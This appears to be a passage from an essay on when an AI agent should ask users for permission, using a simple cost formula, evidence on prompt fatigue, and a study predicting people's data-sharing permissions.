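The rule treats each question as a separate interruption, but frequent questions also make people less careful. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accept 93% of permission prompts, and that over time they stop paying close attention to what they are approving. The 93% alone doesn't prove inattention, since most of the requests may have been reasonable. But declining attention fits Zhang and colleagues' experiment, in which many people approved messages without noticing the private facts in them, and it may be one reason experienced users turn on auto-approval.

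If Anna reads a prompt properly with probability a, asking prevents only that share of mistakes, and it pays when

a × q × L > C

If an AI system has a 10% chance of error, and asking the user a question imposes a burden of 1 unit on her, asking is worthwhile when an error would cause a loss of more than about 11 units, assuming she reads nine in ten prompts. If she reads only one in ten, the loss has to exceed 100 units.

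A developer who adds trivial questions as a precaution can therefore easily make the assistant less safe, because users become less likely to read the important prompts. Suppose ten trivial questions lower the chance that Anna reads an important prompt from 90% to 50%, and that prompt guards against a 10% chance of an error that would cause a loss of 500. The expected damage is 0.4 × 0.1 × 500 = 20, or 2 for each trivial question, which is twice the harm of the interruption itself.

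### Predicting the answer instead

An AI system can ask people less often by predicting their answers. Wu and colleagues built a system that combines a person's earlier permissions with those of people who answered similarly. It was 85.1% accurate at predicting whether someone would always or never share a given piece of data, and 94.4% accurate on the 25.9% of requests where it was most confident.

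People in the study allowed 69% of these requests, so a system that always predicted "share" would have been right 69% of the time. Without a record of a person's earlier permissions, the prediction system was right 66.9% of the time. Adding the person's answers about one to four tasks raised this to 77.7%. Asking a few questions therefore improved the system's predictions more than all the other data it had about a person, including age, education and attitudes to privacy.

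Some errors were also more harmful than others. The system would have allowed 15% of the requests that people wanted to refuse. Accuracy varied between people too, from an average of 98% for the most predictable fifth to 70% for the least predictable fifth. The people it predicted worst tended to be those whose willingness to share differed most between areas such as health and finance, and they may most need an assistant to respect those differences.

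The confident predictions are wrong 5.6% of the time, so under the rule for asking, the assistant can act on them when a mistake would be less than about 18 times as bad as asking a question. The rest are wrong about 18% of the time, which lowers the limit to between 5 and 6 times. Wrongly sending someone's passport to a travel site would exceed both limits, so even a confident prediction is a poor basis for doing it.

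Wu and colleagues tested the system only on answers of "always share" and "never share". People could also answer "yes, but ask me next time" or "no, but ask me next time", and did so more than half the time. The accuracy figures therefore leave out the cases where people said they didn't want a standing rule.

Wu and colleagues cite research showing that phone users often granted too many or too few permissions because of confusing interfaces, poor understanding or fatigue. A model trained on such choices would learn those mistakes as if they were preferences. Earlier systems for predicting phone permissions dealt with a small, fixed set of data types, but an AI agent may need data that nobody has asked the user about before.

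We don't know how long predictions about agents stay accurate, because Wu and colleagues collected each person's answers in a single session of about 18 minutes. A developer could find out by asking people, months later, about a random sample of the permissions the system predicted for them. The system shouldn't reveal its prediction first, because some people would probably accept it even if it was wrong, just as most people accepted the swapped answers in the choice-blindness experiments.
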